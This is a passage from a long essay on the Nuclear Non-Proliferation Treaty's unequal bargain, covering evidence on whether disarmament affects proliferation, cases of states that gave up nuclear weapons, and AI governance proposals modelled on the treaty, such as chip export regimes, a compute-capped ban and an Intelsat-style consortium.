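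This is good evidence against the simple idea that fewer American warheads mean fewer foreign bomb programmes, but weaker evidence against linkage in general. The size of the American arsenal varies by year but not by country, so Kroenig had only 67 values for it, however many countries he included. With so few values, which rose until 1967 and then mostly fell, he could easily have missed a moderate effect.

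The American arsenal also stayed in the thousands throughout the treaty's life, so the data cannot show how other states would react if the United States came close to disarming. Knopf argues that non-nuclear-weapon states care less about the number of warheads than about whether the nuclear powers mean to keep them indefinitely. He thought American ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would be an especially strong signal, but the Senate has never approved it, so the effect of that signal is untested.

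President Obama's support for disarmament in his first term provided a partial test. *The Incoherence of “Disarmament versus Nonproliferation”*, published on the former American official Christopher Ford's website, New Paradigms Forum, argues that developing countries changed their positions "precisely not at all" in response. In August 2012 the Non-Aligned Movement met in Tehran and unanimously endorsed Iran's interpretation of the NPT. A companion essay, *Disarmament Versus Nonproliferation?*, adds that proliferation problems had worsened over two decades in which the largest arsenals were shrinking fast.

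The evidence from those years is more mixed than Ford claims on his site. In June 2010 the Security Council imposed new sanctions on Iran by twelve votes to two, with several developing countries in favor. The two opponents, Brazil and Turkey, had just negotiated their own compromise with Tehran. No one can tell whether Obama's speeches won any of those votes. Two decades of cuts did not stop North Korea, perhaps because it had other reasons for wanting a bomb.

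*Nonproliferation, Security, and the Future U.S. Nuclear Posture* (2008) attributes proliferation since the Cold War more to regional conflicts and the strength of American conventional forces than to American nuclear policy. If that is right, the United States could give up all its nuclear weapons and still frighten the same governments, because it would keep its conventional forces. A small nuclear arsenal would also be more useful against the United States if it had no nuclear weapons of its own.

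### Whether the treaty restrains its members

A broken pledge to disarm can weaken the treaty's restraint only if the treaty restrains some states to begin with. Most members have never tried to build a bomb, but this is weak evidence that the treaty stopped them, because states choose whether to join. Ireland did not want nuclear weapons and signed readily, while India wanted to keep the option and stayed out. Comparing members with non-members therefore partly compares countries that do not want a bomb with countries that do, and this selection bias makes the treaty look more effective than it is.

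The treaty may actually hold other members back. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* gives the example of a government that wants weapons but joins under pressure from its allies, and is then obstructed by inspectors. Another government might inherit membership from its predecessors and stay for fear that leaving would reveal its plans. These countries look just like Ireland in the data, and they have every reason to pretend to be like it.

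In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu listed thirteen earlier statistical studies. Six had found less proliferation among treaty members, and seven had found mixed results or no significant relationship. To reduce the selection problem, Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty in each year, given its circumstances. They then matched members with non-members that had a similar likelihood of ratifying and were similar in other respects.

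CSIS reports that countries outside the treaty had an estimated 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for members.

Matching cannot control for a state's secret wish for nuclear weapons, but Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such a hidden factor would have to be quite powerful to reverse their finding. The treaty probably restrains some members, though the true effect may well be smaller than the estimate because there are so few bomb programmes to study.

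If the estimate is even roughly right, the treaty has restrained its members although the five recognized nuclear powers have not fulfilled Article VI. Restraint evidently did not require disarmament, but members might have shown more restraint if the five had disarmed.

### Cheating by other members

Kaplow studied a different broken promise, the pledge not to seek nuclear weapons. He asked whether treaty members other than the five nuclear powers were more likely to seek such weapons between 1968 and 2010 when other members had begun to cheat. He measured cheating by the change over three years in the number of members with nuclear weapons programmes, and controlled for wealth, recent wars, nuclear-armed rivals, alliances and other factors.

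Kaplow's estimates imply that each additional cheat roughly doubled the odds that a member had a weapons programme. These odds were normally very low, so most states remained unlikely to have a programme even after the odds doubled. The effect appeared only when at least a quarter of members had accepted serious inspections. Before that, Kaplow suggests, governments could learn little about what their neighbours were doing from a lack of scandals.

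Studying only members avoids a direct comparison with states that refused to join, but selection bias remains because members chose to belong. By Kaplow's count, only nine countries had weapons programmes while they belonged to the treaty, and several of these may have had common causes. His definition of the trend also does not exclude the country whose behaviour he is trying to explain, so a state that started a programme would itself have worsened the trend.

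Still, the finding is plausible and fits what governments said before the treaty. In 1962 the UN Secretary-General asked states under what conditions they would renounce nuclear weapons. Most of the 62 that replied said they would renounce them only if their neighbours did. *Compliance*, a chapter of Kaplow's book *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), describes this as the fundamental bargain of the treaty, in which each member complies as long as the others do.

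Kaplow sets aside the five nuclear powers' failure to disarm as a separate question, and his data cannot be used to answer it. But if he is right about the fundamental bargain, the main thing most states received for giving up the bomb was other states' restraint, rather than the disarmament pledge in Article VI, and they have mostly received that restraint.

### Four countries and their reasons

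No member of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty has built nuclear weapons while subject to its safeguards, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. A member that wants the weapons must therefore deceive the inspectors or leave the treaty, and North Korea did both.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, largely because the Soviet Union made membership a condition of supplying power reactors. It did not sign a safeguards agreement until 1992, soon after the United States had withdrawn its nuclear weapons from South Korea. This is a rare case in which a nuclear power's cuts seem to have helped persuade a reluctant state to cooperate.

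The cooperation did not last long. Inspectors found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and they asked to see two suspicious sites. In March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, complaining of American military exercises and of bias at the IAEA. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two reactors.

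That agreement broke down in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. It blamed American hostility. President Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil" and was preparing to invade Iraq, another member. North Korea complained of American nuclear threats because it feared an attack, and whether Washington was negotiating in good faith with Moscow had little to do with its decision to leave.

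North Korea's arsenal gives South Korea an obvious reason to want a bomb, and so does doubt about whether an American president would risk San Francisco to save Seoul. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said his country might build its own nuclear weapons if the threat grew. His successor, Lee Jae-myung, has opposed the idea, but polls have often found around 70 per cent of South Koreans in favour. A 2022 report by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that about a quarter of supporters gave prestige as their main reason, while a larger group named threats other than North Korea, presumably China above all.

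Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament in March 2025 that the country should look into options connected with nuclear weapons. He said Poland would be safer with its own arsenal but that getting one would take a very long time. He was worried about Russia and about whether the United States would still defend Europe. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would do the same "as soon as possible", and he repeated the point in 2023.

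Article VI plays almost no part in these three debates. If the United States disarmed alone, some South Korean and Polish politicians would see that as a reason to build a bomb. Russian and Chinese weapons, by contrast, frighten those countries' neighbours, so real disarmament by either would weaken the case for a Polish or South Korean bomb. But Polish politicians would not be much calmer if Russia negotiated more sincerely while keeping its arsenal.

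Leaders do not always give their real reasons for seeking the bomb. But a government that wanted a respectable excuse could easily cite the five recognized nuclear powers' broken promise to disarm, as Jaswant Singh did for India after its 1998 tests. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty seldom do so, which suggests that they do not expect the excuse to persuade anyone.

Resentment could also build up among voters. GlobeScan's *Global Attitudes toward Nuclear Weapons* found that 36 per cent of respondents in 27 countries without nuclear weapons wanted their country to develop them, while 37 per cent were against it. These figures need caution because many respondents in such countries either did not know whether theirs already had the bomb or wrongly believed that it did. *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* reports a 2023 survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries, who tended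 to support nuclear arsenals for deterrence but also to want all nuclear weapons eliminated. Someone who holds both views might want their country to have the bomb without feeling any particular grievance about the treaty.

### The stability of the unequal bargain

The evidence suggests that an unequal bargain can last long after the stronger side has failed to deliver, as long as the weaker members have other reasons to keep it, such as fear of one another and of punishment. The treaty's five nuclear powers therefore have little reason to think disarmament is urgent.

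During the negotiations, Sweden tried to make a lack of progress on disarmament an explicit ground for leaving the treaty, but Harries records that the attempt failed. He considers a mass withdrawal over disarmament practically out of the question. He thinks trouble would first show in other ways, such as states no longer attending review meetings, or governments that have always defended the treaty no longer doing so.

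A new nuclear state would probably threaten the bargain more than another failed review conference would. In Kaplow's theory, each member stops complying if compliance by others falls below a certain level. That level is very low for Ireland, but a country with dangerous neighbours and a large nuclear industry may comply only if almost everyone else does. If such a country left, it could lead the next most nervous one to leave too, and a treaty that had looked stable for decades could unravel quickly.

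Resentment of the five might matter most at that point. If South Korea announced that it had a bomb, the United States would have to decide whether to punish an ally, and the treaty's other supporters would want sanctions to discourage Japan and Taiwan from following. Sanctions would require help from countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, which have asked the five to disarm for decades and watched the nuclear suppliers make an exception for India. These countries would still have good reasons to help, but this time they might ask for something in return and prefer to receive it first.

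## States that gave up nuclear weapons or offered to

Disputes about who should act first are older than the NPT. In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, a true monopoly that none of the five has had since 1949. It offered to give them up under international control, but the offer failed. Still, states that have nuclear weapons do not always keep them. South Africa later dismantled its own bombs, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the ones they had inherited from the Soviet Union.

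### The American plan of 1946

In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked five consultants for a plan to control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, chaired the group, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

The consultants did not believe that inspectors could police national nuclear industries. As Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, they wanted a UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the raw materials for bombs and run every dangerous plant. Countries could still operate power reactors under its licence. The Authority would spread its plants around the world, so that if a government seized the ones on its territory, other countries would have a clear warning and plants of their own to respond with.

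*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer, Thomas and colleagues, 1946) accepted that the American monopoly could not be permanent. It predicted that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years whatever the United States did. This made it easier to offer to give up the monopoly, since international control would only hasten its loss.

Officials who expected a longer lead were less interested. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, sat on Acheson's committee and signed its letter recommending the report. But he thought the United States could give up the bomb only once the world had enforceably outlawed war, and he doubted this would ever happen. He also believed the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium to catch up soon. Zaidi and Dafoe find that this confidence was common in Washington and that many officials therefore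 had little fear of an arms race.

### Controls first, weapons last

The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* set only one requirement for the order of events, which was that the Authority begin by finding and controlling the world's uranium and thorium, because nothing else would work without that. It left most of the remaining schedule to negotiation, including the date when the United States would stop making bombs. In his cover letter to the report, Acheson (1946) stressed that the plan did not require the United States to stop at the outset or at any specific time, and that the American government would decide.

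The consultants also reassured their readers that if the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would still be ahead, because the existing plants would be on its soil. The report leaked in March 1946, so Soviet officials could read this too. The consultants thought the timing of the steps would affect whether other countries accepted the plan but not whether it could work. This was an odd distinction, because international control cannot work if the main rival refuses to join.

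President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and he changed several of them. He put more emphasis on punishing violators and gave private companies a larger role in mining.

In the speech now known as *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), given on 14 June, Baruch proposed that the United States stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after a control system was operating and the penalties were in place. He said a country needed more than words to reassure it before it gave up a "winning" weapon.

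Baruch also demanded that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto punishment for breaking the rules. He argued that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, which would leave too little time for a long debate. The Soviet Union saw the veto as essential protection because the United States and its allies could usually outvote it at the UN.

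The quarrel over the veto was probably a distraction. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, even by going to war, and a UN veto could not stop them. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and think Baruch made the veto sound so important to the American public that he could no longer compromise on it.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order on 19 June. Under his draft, all countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. It had no provision for inspection. According to *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, this made the draft unacceptable to Truman, who refused to "throw away our gun" until he was sure the rest of the world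 could not arm.

### Why neither side could accept the other's order

Gromyko's proposal would have required the United States to destroy its bombs without any way to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The Soviet Union was doing so, under a crash programme that Stalin had launched in August 1945, as the historian David Holloway recounts in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. If Washington had accepted the Soviet terms and Stalin had continued the programme, Moscow would have held the monopoly within a few years.

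The order of steps in Baruch's plan posed a different danger to the Soviet Union, which would have had to reveal its uranium deposits, and later its nuclear sites, while the United States still had bombs and was making more. The Soviets feared that the United States would use this information to choose targets. This fear was reasonable, since several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which Moscow would have to accept the Baruch Plan or see its nuclear facilities destroyed.

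The United States could also have stopped after the survey of raw materials, having given up very little and learned a great deal. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Wallace raised the same problem in a letter to Truman in July 1946. He said that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence* (Wallace, 1946), an abridged version of the letter, urges Truman to negotiate a definite sequence of steps and asks how Americans would feel if only Russia had the bomb. Truman later asked Wallace to resign.

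One possible answer was an exchange in small stages, and in December 1945 the State Department had prepared a plan that would have let one stage begin before the previous one was complete. But information is hard to trade this way, because a government cannot take back the location of a secret plant if the other side stops cooperating. However the plan was drafted, any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have made the Soviet Union feel exposed to attack.

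The Soviet position changed between 1946 and 1948. In November 1946 Stalin let his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, propose permanent international inspection. The following March, according to *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, a newspaper report from the time on Papers Past, Gromyko still insisted that the United States destroy its bombs before anyone signed a treaty on control. In June 1947 the Soviet Union suggested periodic inspections of mines and plants, plus special visits if inspectors suspected a violation. In 1948 it offered to bring the ban and the controls into force at the same time. By then neither government trusted the other enough for the offer to matter much, and the United States considered periodic inspections too weak.

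The Atomic Energy Commission endorsed Baruch's proposals at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked them. OSTI's *international control*, part of a US government history of the bomb, says the plan was a dead letter by early 1947.

The order of the steps does not fully explain the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes would each have been enough to defeat the plan, and that by the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, but Gromyko took part in the negotiations. If he was right, each government could safely offer to disarm because it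 knew the other would refuse the order it proposed.

Molotov told the General Assembly in October 1946 that Baruch's plan was a device for keeping the American monopoly. Critics of the NPT made a similar charge decades later. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who also conclude that Moscow rejected the plan because it seemed designed to cement American dominance. Oppenheimer and Lilienthal surely did not intend that, but their plan would have allowed it for years.

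The American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 by August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. That test ended the four-year American monopoly, so nobody found out whether the United States would have taken the final step in its own plan.

### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It enriched uranium at a plant near Pretoria and made six bombs between the late 1970s and 1989, leaving a seventh unfinished. They were simple devices designed to be dropped from aircraft, similar in principle to the Hiroshima bomb.

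South Africa's white minority government feared an attack by Soviet-backed forces. Cuba had sent troops to neighbouring Angola, and by 1988 it had about 50,000 there. South African planners hoped to use their six bombs to frighten the United States into helping, and did not expect to win a war with them. They planned to keep the weapons secret at first, reveal them privately to Western governments if the country was in serious danger, and finally announce or test one.

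That danger receded quickly. In December 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw from Angola, and South Africa agreed to grant independence to Namibia, which it had long occupied. The Soviet Union was also losing interest in the region. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon decided to end the programme. Engineers took the bombs apart in 1990 and 1991, though Asterisk dates the dismantling to 1989, the year of his decision.

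De Klerk was also preparing to negotiate an end to apartheid. He released Nelson Mandela in February 1990, and a government led by Mandela's African National Congress (ANC) was now a real possibility. Many observers suspect that de Klerk did not want the ANC, which had friends in Libya and Cuba, to inherit the bombs. If so, he gave up weapons that he expected to lose to his opponents anyway. He gave other reasons, mainly that the threat had gone and that the weapons stood in the way of ending South Africa's isolation. All of these explanations are plausible, and the events came so close together that it is hard to tell which reasons drove his decision.

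South Africa disarmed without bargaining with anyone, so it avoided the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan. It closed the enrichment plant, melted down the bomb cores and joined the NPT in July 1991, but did not admit that it had ever had a bomb until De Klerk told parliament in March 1993. By then officials had shredded most of the technical documents, partly to keep the designs from spreading.

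The secrecy made the inspectors' work harder. The IAEA had to establish that a government which had hidden six bombs was not still hiding others. Its inspectors used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to estimate how much bomb-grade uranium it could have made, then compared that estimate with the amount South Africa declared. After de Klerk's announcement they could also visit former weapons sites and interview staff, and they watched workers make two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert unusable. They found no sign that South Africa had kept a weapon, or the material for one, outside its declaration.

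Such calculations always leave some uncertainty, but it was tolerable for a small programme whose managers were cooperating. Inspectors would have had far more trouble if the government had wanted to mislead them.

South Africa received full membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and an easier return to international life after giving up its bombs, though the end of apartheid did much more for that return. It received no direct payment for the bombs. Giving them up also gave it unusual authority at the 1995 conference that extended the treaty. It still has roughly 200 kg of bomb-grade uranium, now under inspection, and has refused American requests to part with it. It could therefore rebuild a small arsenal sooner than a country starting from nothing, although no South African government since 1994 has shown any wish to.

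### The weapons the Soviet Union left behind

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, about 1,900 of its strategic warheads were in Ukraine and 1,400 in Kazakhstan. Belarus had 81 mobile missiles with one warhead each. Thousands of tactical weapons were also outside Russia, and Russian forces had collected them by May 1992.

Ukraine gave up the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal by number of warheads, but it could not have ordered a launch, because Moscow kept the codes. Ukraine took administrative command of the units on its territory and could perhaps have obstructed a launch. Its engineers might have found a way round the electronic locks in a year or two. Ukraine had a factory that built long-range missiles, but nowhere to make new warheads or properly maintain the old ones. Becoming a nuclear power was a serious option for Ukraine, but it would have had to fund the effort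 while both Washington and Moscow tried to stop it.

In Lisbon in May 1992, all three countries promised to join the NPT without nuclear weapons. Kazakhstan and Belarus then caused few difficulties. The Soviet Union had carried out more than 450 nuclear tests in Kazakhstan, where a large protest movement had helped to close the test site. Kazakhstan's government also wanted Western investment. Belarus had suffered the worst of the Chernobyl fallout and did not regard Russia as an enemy.

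Ukraine worried about Russia, and some Russian politicians were already claiming Crimea. In November 1993 Ukraine's parliament approved the START treaty on conditions that would have let the country keep much of the arsenal for the time being. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer had argued that summer that Ukraine should keep nuclear weapons because no other deterrent against Russia would be reliable.

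In January 1994, Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk agreed that Ukraine would send its warheads to Russia for dismantling in return for reactor fuel, American aid and relief from some of its energy debts. Within the first ten months, Ukraine was to hand over at least 200 warheads, and Russia was to deliver fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. Exchanging in batches was a sensible answer to mutual distrust, since neither side would lose more than one batch if the other cheated. The last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996.

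In Budapest on 5 December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum promising to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also promised to ask the UN Security Council to act if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. Belarus and Kazakhstan received similar memorandums. American officials insisted on calling the promises "assurances" because "guarantee" might have implied a duty to fight like the one the United States has towards its NATO allies.

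Russia seized Crimea in early 2014 and then backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine asked for the consultations, but Russia did not take part. President Putin suggested that the overthrow of Ukraine's government had produced a new state to which Russia had promised nothing. Other Russian officials said that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons. Neither argument is convincing, because a change of government did not make Ukraine a new state, and Russia had also promised in the memorandum to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it.

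The United States and Britain responded with sanctions and some aid, which was consistent with the little they had promised. On 19 February 2022 President Zelensky said that if consultations failed again, Ukraine would have reason to doubt everything it had agreed to in 1994. Russia launched a full-scale invasion five days later. The Western powers then sent large quantities of weapons but did not send troops to fight.

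Russia therefore kept its promise for about as long as it wanted to, because by 2014 Ukraine had nothing left to withhold. The non-nuclear-weapon states have the same commitment problem with the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, though for them the result has mostly been disappointment rather than an invasion like Ukraine's.

Bill Clinton said in 2023 that he felt a personal stake in Russia's war against Ukraine because he had persuaded Ukraine to give up its nuclear weapons. Working weapons might well have deterred Russia. But if Ukraine had tried to take control of the arsenal in 1993, it would have faced sanctions while its economy was collapsing, and perhaps a Russian attack long before the weapons were ready.

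In 2022 Belarus removed from its constitution the commitment to be free of nuclear weapons. The next year Russia announced that it was again basing tactical warheads there, under Russian control.

### What the cases have in common

| | Who controlled the weapons | Threat | Domestic change | Price received | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1946 (offer only) | American government | Growing rivalry with Moscow | None | None | Neither side accepted the other's terms |
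| South Africa | Its own government | Fell sharply from 1988 | End of minority rule approaching | No payment; easier return from isolation | IAEA, after dismantling |
| Ukraine | Moscow held the launch codes | Russia | Newly independent | Fuel, debt relief, aid, assurances | Warheads went to Russia; START inspectors checked missiles and silos |
| Belarus and Kazakhstan | Moscow held the launch codes | Low at the time | Newly independent | Aid, assurances | Same as Ukraine |

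All four countries that disarmed were going through a change of regime, and their leaders wanted international acceptance more than nuclear weapons. The weapons were also of little immediate use to them. South Africa had control of its bombs but no longer faced the threat they were built for. Ukraine could not fire the missiles, although it still had an enemy. No country has yet given up working nuclear weapons of its own while still facing the threat that led it to build them.

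Four countries are a small sample, and three of them inherited their weapons when the Soviet Union collapsed. Still, the five nuclear-weapon states look very different from all four. The five control their weapons, have organised their defence around them for decades, and have always had at least one armed rival as a reason to keep them.

Russia in the 1990s came closest to the pattern. It had a new government, a ruined economy, much less to fear from the West and a strong desire for Western money. It cut its arsenal deeply but never considered giving it up entirely. Its conventional forces were falling apart, so nuclear weapons became more important to its defence, and they were one of the few remaining signs that it was a great power. The United States did not ask it to disarm completely. Washington wanted one nuclear successor to the Soviet Union instead of four, and it helped pay to move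 the other three states' warheads to Russia.

Britain might have disarmed through an ordinary election. The Labour Party campaigned in 1983 and 1987 on a promise to give up British nuclear weapons, lost both times, and dropped the policy in 1989. When Labour returned to power in 1997, the Soviet threat was gone, but the party was committed to keeping the weapons.

It is also hard to think of an offer that would persuade any of the five to disarm. South Africa and Ukraine had to give up their weapons to join the NPT in good standing, but the five already have that standing with their weapons and can afford their own reactors and fuel. The most valuable offer would be their rivals' disarmament, which again raises the question of who should disarm first.

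Checking the result would also be far harder. The IAEA could account for South Africa's uranium because one small plant had made it over about a decade. Russia and the United States produced bomb material at many sites for more than forty years, and some early records are poor. A 1 per cent error in counting Russia's present warheads would leave more than fifty unaccounted for, several times as many as South Africa built. A rival that had disarmed completely could not ignore that uncertainty.

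## How proposals for advanced AI copy the nuclear bargain

Several plans for controlling advanced AI offer other countries a trade like the one in the NPT. A country agrees not to build the most powerful systems and in return gets access to safer ones or to the computer chips that run them. The plans differ most in what the leading countries promise about their own position.

Two AI proposals from 2024 borrowed language from the nuclear age. In "Chips for Peace", Cullen O'Keefe, an American lawyer who works on AI policy, proposed that the United States and its allies regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and keep chips from countries that undercut the rules. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies take the lead in powerful AI and offer the benefits to countries that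 supported the coalition. He likened this to Atoms for Peace, the programme for sharing civil nuclear technology that President Eisenhower announced in 1953. Neither writer set a date for the leading countries to share control.

### Chips in return for inspection

The Secure Chips Agreement is the closest copy of the treaty. Belfield (2024) describes it in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* as an NPT for state-of-the-art AI chips. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of these chips to any country that did not meet the safety and security rules of a new International AI Agency. Article III of the NPT similarly makes safeguards a condition of nuclear exports.

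A country that wanted the chips would have to regulate its AI companies, keep track of its chips and accept monitoring. Belfield thinks chips would be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a buyer cannot escape the exporters' control by stockpiling them. Later versions of the scheme could add a processor to each chip that would slow or stop the chip unless another party regularly renewed a certificate.

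The agreement is fairer than the NPT in one respect, because it has no cutoff date like 1 January 1967. Any country could qualify by following the rules, which would also bind the exporters' own AI companies. But the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would keep the means of making the chips, and the agreement does not oblige them to share it or to relax their control at any particular time. The nuclear suppliers similarly sold reactors widely but withheld the technology for making fuel.

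Belfield expects critics to accuse the agreement, like the NPT, of creating an "unfair divide" between states that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and states that are not. He answers that American export controls already exist and will continue, and that his agreement would at least give excluded countries, including China, a way to qualify. This is a good reason to prefer the agreement to the present controls, but it will not satisfy a government that objects to both the agreement and the controls.

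He also proposes a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would build the most advanced AI. Allies would contribute money, chips, energy and researchers. He considers several voting systems but expects Washington to make the decisions and notify or consult the others. Their main protection would be the option to withdraw, which is most effective while the project still needs their contributions.

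### Deterrence among the strongest

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject the idea that one country should hold a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They argue that if the United States began a project like a secret weapons programme to build it, China would act to avoid being dominated. It could corrupt the training data, attack the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

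*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each power holds back because it expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt at dominance. Force, or the threat of it, would therefore restrain a holder of AGI more than its promises would.

The strongest countries can restrain one another by threatening each other's data centres, but Kenya, for example, could not credibly threaten an American one. For everyone outside the group of "responsible" powers, the strategy relies on nonproliferation, which means tracking AI chips and guarding the files that contain a trained model. The intended targets are "rogue actors", which include terrorist groups and small pariah states. The strategy does not specify who would decide which states are pariahs.

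Hendrycks and colleagues take the NPT as their model here and describe it as an agreement that united the powers to keep nuclear material from terrorists. This misdescribes the treaty governments signed in 1968. Its articles restrict states and never mention terrorists, and the countries that worried its sponsors included West Germany and Japan. The description also leaves out what the five nuclear powers promised in return, so an AI policy based on it can copy the restrictions without the disarmament pledge.

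The long-term hope in the strategy is that governments will develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision, with "negotiated benefit-sharing", once AI has made countries richer and relations have improved. The standoff is not meant to last for decades, but the strategy sets no deadline and gives outsiders no part in deciding when it ends.

They are more careful about promises within a country. They point out that if AI takes over most work, a government could share the wealth at first and later withhold it. They therefore suggest giving each citizen a digital key to a portion of the country's computing power, which only that citizen could activate or rent out. This directly addresses the commitment problem, because people would hold something the government needed. The strategy does not propose a similar key for other countries.

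### A ban that applies to everyone

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence to destroy humanity if anyone builds it soon. The treaty would create no class of holders, because it would ban the United States and China from building superintelligence as firmly as it would ban Kenya.

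The draft enforces the ban by limiting the computation used to train an AI model. It prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²², with some exceptions for uses such as medical technology. It also restricts research that could make powerful AI cheaper to build. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Countries could keep using existing AI, so the companies with the best models when the treaty took effect would keep that lead, although the treaty would also limit further training of those models.

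The treaty would apply the same prohibitions to every country that joined, but it would give the United States and China more power than the rest. Those two would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, and each could veto decisions of the treaty's technical agency. An Indian laboratory that wanted to carry out a medium-sized training run would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The technical agency would pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing. Short-notice inspections would need the council's consensus, so either country could block one at its own sites.

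Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by saying it reflects where AI is developed, and they allow for more members on the council. They also expect American and Chinese intelligence agencies to watch each other whatever the council decides, which should reassure those two governments more than it reassures anyone else.

The ban has no end date and would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might take decades. Possible signs of that include a research field with years of success in making AI systems do what people intend, and a broad consensus that the methods work. The nuclear powers have also named conditions for disarmament, and nobody can clearly judge whether those have been met. But the nuclear powers keep their weapons while they wait, whereas the United States and China would have to do without superintelligence along with everyone else,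 so delay would not give either of them a monopoly.

In its present form, the draft would prevent anyone from having superintelligence, so it needs no promise to share it later. This postpones the question of who will control superintelligence. One suggested condition for lifting the ban is a globally monitored development project, and governments would still have to agree on who ran it.

### The satellite consortium

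The most detailed plan for sharing control comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the international consortium that built the first global communications satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the consortium's history.

In the early 1960s the United States was well ahead in communications satellites and could have built a system alone. The Kennedy administration wanted a global system to gain influence in developing countries and win a victory over the Soviet Union in space. It also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which would probably have served mainly rich countries. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to build the system with foreign partners.

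European governments considered threatening to launch a rival system, but their technology was too far behind, so they negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and the Europeans signed interim agreements that gave the Americans 60.1 per cent of the votes and guaranteed them at least 50.5 per cent as other countries joined. The agreements also made COMSAT the system's manager.

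Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For a few of these, including budgets and launches, the extra share needed fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so if all three sided with the United States, the Europeans could only delay such a decision.

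The United States' partners in Intelsat accepted American control in exchange for a commitment to negotiate permanent terms. The United States had to call a conference, and every member would help decide the result. The talks began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American share of the votes at 40 per cent, regardless of how much the United States used the system, and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979.

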